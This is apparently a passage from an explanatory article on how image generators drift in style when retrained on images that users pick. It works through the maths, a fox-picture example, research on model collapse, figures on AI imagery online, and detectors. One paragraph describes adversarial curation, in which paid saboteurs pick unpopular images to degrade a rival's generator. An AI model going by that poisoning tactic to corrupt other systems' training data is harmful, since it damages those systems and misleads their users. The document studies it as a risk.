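$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}$$

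where $r_*$ is the highest reward the first generator can reach. In the example, $e^r$ is 2 for a watercolour and 1 for a photograph. The average rises from 1.5 to 1.583 in the first round, a little more than the guaranteed 0.0625. The gains shrink as photographs disappear, because the remaining pictures differ less in reward. In the end, the variance of the reward is zero.

The pictures can still differ from one another. Under the theorem, if users liked pastels exactly as much as watercolours, both would survive in their original proportions. In practice, exact ties are unlikely, and model collapse could eliminate one of the two styles by chance.

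### Why t rounds equal β = 1/t

When users choose from a very large number of images, each round simply multiplies a picture's probability by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescales. After $t$ rounds, the generator's distribution is

$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{\,t\,r(x)}$$

After $t$ rounds of picking, the distribution of images is the same as the target of reward training, $p_0(x)\,e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$, with $\beta = 1/t$. Each further round therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty for leaving the base model. Ten rounds match reward training at $\beta = 0.1$, even if no developer used a reward.

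The equivalence is exact only when K, the number of images users choose from, is very large. With the two-to-one preference, the first round raises the share of watercolours from 50% to 58% when users see two images, 63% when they see four, as on Midjourney, and 67% when they see a very large number. Even then, users sometimes pick a photograph. Best-of-n selection always keeps the highest-scoring image, so retraining on its results would change the mix much faster.

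Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as planes and cats. In each round, the generator made 50,000 images, and a simulated user picked 2,500 of them. When the reward was an image classifier's confidence that an image showed a plane, planes took over within ten rounds. This is unsurprising because the settings made an image with 100% confidence about 148 times as likely to be picked as one with 0%.

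Their other experiment is more relevant to taste. The reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class. Some classes still grew at the expense of others, presumably because the classifier recognised them more easily. A taste predictor that scores one kind of subject slightly higher could have the same effect without anyone intending it. The classes stayed roughly balanced when two-thirds of each round's training data were real photographs.

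### What real data changes

Real images hold the mix in place because they return to the training data unchanged every round. Suppose half of each round's data is real and evenly split between watercolours and photographs. The share of watercolours then settles where

$$p = \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\frac{p(4-p)}{3}$$

which gives 58%. With 25% real data it settles at 71%, and with 10% at 86%. Real data also preserve any imbalance of their own. If 70% of the real foxes were watercolours, perhaps because an aesthetic filter had chosen them, the share would settle at 76% with half real data.

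In Schaeffer and colleagues' more realistic case, developers keep their old data and add to it, and the outcome falls between these results. The last column below assumes that each round adds a batch of picked images as large as the original dataset.

| Round | Only picked images, two at a time | Only picked images, from a very large number | Half real, two at a time | Old data kept, two at a time |
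| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 58% | 67% | 54% | 54% |
| 2 | 66% | 80% | 56% | 57% |
| 3 | 74% | 89% | 57% | 59% |
| 10 | 98% | 99.9% | 58% | 66% |
| In the long run | 100% | 100% | 58% | 100% |

If the old data were kept, watercolours would need roughly a thousand rounds to reach 90%, so the long-run results are a poor guide to the next few generators. The percentage would rise faster if each batch of generated images were larger than the last.

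*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) shows that without real data, even a tiny change in weak preferences can completely change the outcome. If users picked watercolours in 51% of mixed pairs, watercolours would eventually take over, reaching 95% after about 150 rounds. At 49%, photographs would take over. If half the training data were real, the share of watercolours in the first case would settle at 50.5%.

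Zhao and colleagues prove that the loop settles if the share of real data exceeds $(K-1)/K$, which is half for two images and three-quarters for four. The loop may also settle with less real data, as it does in the fox example, with 10%.

### Users with different tastes

Ferbach and colleagues assume that all users share one taste, apart from some randomness in their choices. Zhao and colleagues allow tastes to differ and find that, without real data, repeated retraining still converges on the images with the highest average appeal.

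But their model draws a separate random deviation for each picture, so a user who loves one photograph in a set is no more likely to love the next. Real people have more consistent tastes. An equation from Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, describes this better, although they wrote it for sabotage, in which a company pays people to pick unpopular images on a rival's site. When users choose from a very large number of images,

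$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left[(1-\phi)\frac{e^{\,r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\,r}]} + \phi\,\frac{e^{\,\tilde r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\,\tilde r}]}\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the share of users with a different taste $\tilde r$. The same equation works for an honest minority. Suppose most users favour watercolours two to one and the rest favour photographs two to one. If the photograph lovers are a third of users or fewer, photographs still vanish. If they are 40%, photographs settle at 20% of the output.

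The minority keeps its style only if it has enough images to choose from. With only two images per set, photographs vanish even when 40% of users favour them, because those users often see no photograph. A minority of 28%, the share that leaned against the average on abstract art in Higashi's study, would lose its style in this example.

Wei and Zhang prove that even with saboteurs, genuine users' reward still rises if the two groups' tastes are positively correlated. If the correlation is negative, the guarantee fails and the reward may fluctuate. They also warn that adding real data is not a sufficient defence, though it can limit the damage. If saboteurs with the opposite taste made up 60% of users, the share of watercolours would fall to 20% without real data, but only to about 47% if half the training data were real.

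### Generators that learn from each other

Generated images on the web come from many generators, so one company's users can influence another company's model. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, simulated this with two image generators trained on CIFAR-10. One generator's simulated users preferred warm colours, and the other's preferred cool ones. Each generator learned from equal amounts of real images and images picked by users, some of which came from the other generator.

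The researchers then gave the warm-colour generator 2,000 extra picked images per round. The extra images raised its reward by its own users' standard when at most 30% of its generated training images came from the other generator, but lowered it in a setting where that share was larger. Adding the images also reduced the share of real data from 50% to 40%, which may explain part of the change.

Zhang and colleagues identify two ways extra curation can backfire. Too many of the picked images may reflect other people's taste, which pulls the generator away from the taste of its own users. Or the picked images may help at first, but the effect reverses as the two models repeatedly influence each other.

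The evidence for the second mechanism is weaker. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a calculation for a caption model and an image model at the point where retraining no longer changes either. With their numbers, though, retraining would never reach that point, because each round would overshoot it by about 64% more than the last.

The risk of model collapse also depends on where the generated images in a training set come from, not only on how many there are. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models and finds that a model can avoid collapse even when it learns only from generated data, if its sources are stable, and that collapse spreads from models that lack a stable source.

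### What the equations leave out

None of the fox calculations include captions, but captions could weaken the image loop considerably. If someone posts a watercolour with the caption "watercolour of a fox", a later generator learns to make a watercolour when the prompt requests one, and the picture has little effect on what it makes for the prompt "a fox". The default style shifts mainly when captions leave out the style, so developers may prevent part of the drift by writing accurate new captions for web images.

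New styles also can't appear in the equations, because each round multiplies a picture's existing probability, and a style that starts with zero probability stays at zero. In reality, artists invent styles and photographers record new places and fashions. These new pictures help only if developers collect them and don't filter out the unfamiliar ones.

The exposure loop matters because taste can change too, as Guo and colleagues warn. The anecdotes in *生成式AI入侵，被喂食“泔水”的人开始抵抗*, an article by 洄野 (2026) for the Chinese news site ifeng, are mixed. One client sent an illustrator AI-made pictures as the standard for the finished product, but a viewer described the smooth skin and even light of AI-made people as "greasy".

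The exposure loop strengthens the image loop if people copy the AI look, and works against it if they tire of that look. In the fox example, watercolours would stop gaining at 80% if users no longer preferred them at that point. A few anecdotes can't show which reaction is more common.

The article also describes how pictures and stories can become alike without any retraining. Makers of AI-generated short dramas copy whatever has recently attracted viewers, and a scriptwriter says a hit plot quickly leads to many near-identical ones. Someone who saw only the results could mistake this for the effect of generated work returning to the training data.

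### How much generated imagery is in circulation

Generated images have been in large training sets for years. Alemohammad and colleagues found images from at least four earlier systems, including DALL-E and StyleGAN, in LAION-5B, the web collection used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. They didn't measure what share of the collection was generated.

More recent figures are available for stock-image sites. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports that Adobe Stock accepted more than 29 million AI images a month in January and February 2025. Adobe disputes the percentage in the title. That October, a user replying in the forum thread *Images are overwhelmingly AI generated* (2025) put the AI share at about 48% and the number of other items at more than 434 million. These figures, which did not come from Adobe, imply about 400 million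 AI-made items.

On Adobe Stock, selection can also happen before any developer collects the images. According to PetaPixel, Adobe introduced upload limits in May 2025 that depend partly on contributors' past sales, so people whose pictures sell can upload more. A generator trained on the site would learn from a collection that buyers helped shape.

The share of AI imagery on social media probably varies widely between platforms. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found far less of it in Instagram's search results than in TikTok's. In Spain and in Germany, only two of the top 30 Instagram results for #history contained any.

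*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) examined 10,722 posts on several platforms and found that newer posts were more likely to carry an AI label. This could mean that people post more generated content, that they label it more often, or that platforms detect more of it. On YouTube, the labelled share rose sharply in the third quarter of 2026, shortly after the company introduced a new detection system.

洄野 cites an industry report that counted more than 2 billion AI-generated video and audio items in China in 2025. According to official figures in the same article, AI productions made up more than 90% of the 430,000 short dramas released in China in the first eight months of 2026. These figures show how quickly generated material can dominate a format, but they don't cover still images.

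Finding generated images online doesn't show that they have changed a later generator's taste. None of the studies described here traced the loop through successive versions of a generator in public use. To do so, researchers would need to identify the generated images in the training data, remove them, retrain the same model and compare the results. Outsiders can rarely do this because, as Taylor and colleagues note, developers have become cautious about disclosing their training data. The mechanism is well supported, but the size of its effect in current generators is unknown.

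### Ways to weaken the loops

The most direct protection is a permanent supply of real images. An archive from before 2022 would contain few generated images but would miss everything people have made since. Alemohammad and colleagues found that a fixed set of real images only delayed the decay in their experiments, while adding enough new real images in every round of training prevented it. Developers therefore need recent human work as well as an archive, and a way to distinguish that work from generated images.

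Labels that record how an image was made would help, but platforms disagree about what to label. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) compares the policies of 27 platforms. TikTok counts anything that AI has modified as AI-generated, while Pixiv, a Japanese art platform, counts only works that AI made mostly or entirely. A human-made drawing with an AI-made background could therefore go unlabelled on Pixiv. People copy many Pixiv images to Danbooru, so such a drawing could enter an anime generator's training data as human work.

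Automatic detectors can find unlabelled generated images, but they often fail on images from generators they haven't learned to recognise. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025), a detector called NPR was 99.9% accurate on images from the older generator ProGAN, but only about 50% accurate on several kinds of face swap, which is no better than chance.

Adjusting a trained detector can recover some of the lost accuracy. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) reports that correcting the scores of a detector called Effort raised its average accuracy from 79% to 89%. Another option is to keep training detectors on new examples. *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes software that gathered 2,884 images from fact-checkers' articles about AI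 fakes. Training on them improved several detectors, although about 8% of the images in a checked sample had the wrong label.

An imperfect detector can still be useful. Suppose half the images in a collection are generated, and the detector removes 90% of them but also wrongly removes 5% of the real images. About 9.5% of the remaining images would be generated. In the fox example, watercolours would then settle at 51% instead of 58%. However, the real images it removes might be mostly of one kind, such as smooth digital paintings, which would introduce a new bias.

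Developers can also change how they use generated images. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) proposes steering a model away from its own output, so that its new pictures stay closer to the real data. This could counter the model's own errors, but it wouldn't remove a taste already present in the data the developers treat as real.

None of these measures fixes the rater loop, because a taste predictor can learn from generated images even if the generator never does. New raters would bring different tastes, but they would also need different pictures to judge. Developers could show them human artworks, output from older generators and images that the current predictor scores low. They could also choose which images raters compare. If half the pairs contrasted golden light with some other light, the raters' choices would show which they preferred, even if the latest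 generator used golden light in 95% of its images.
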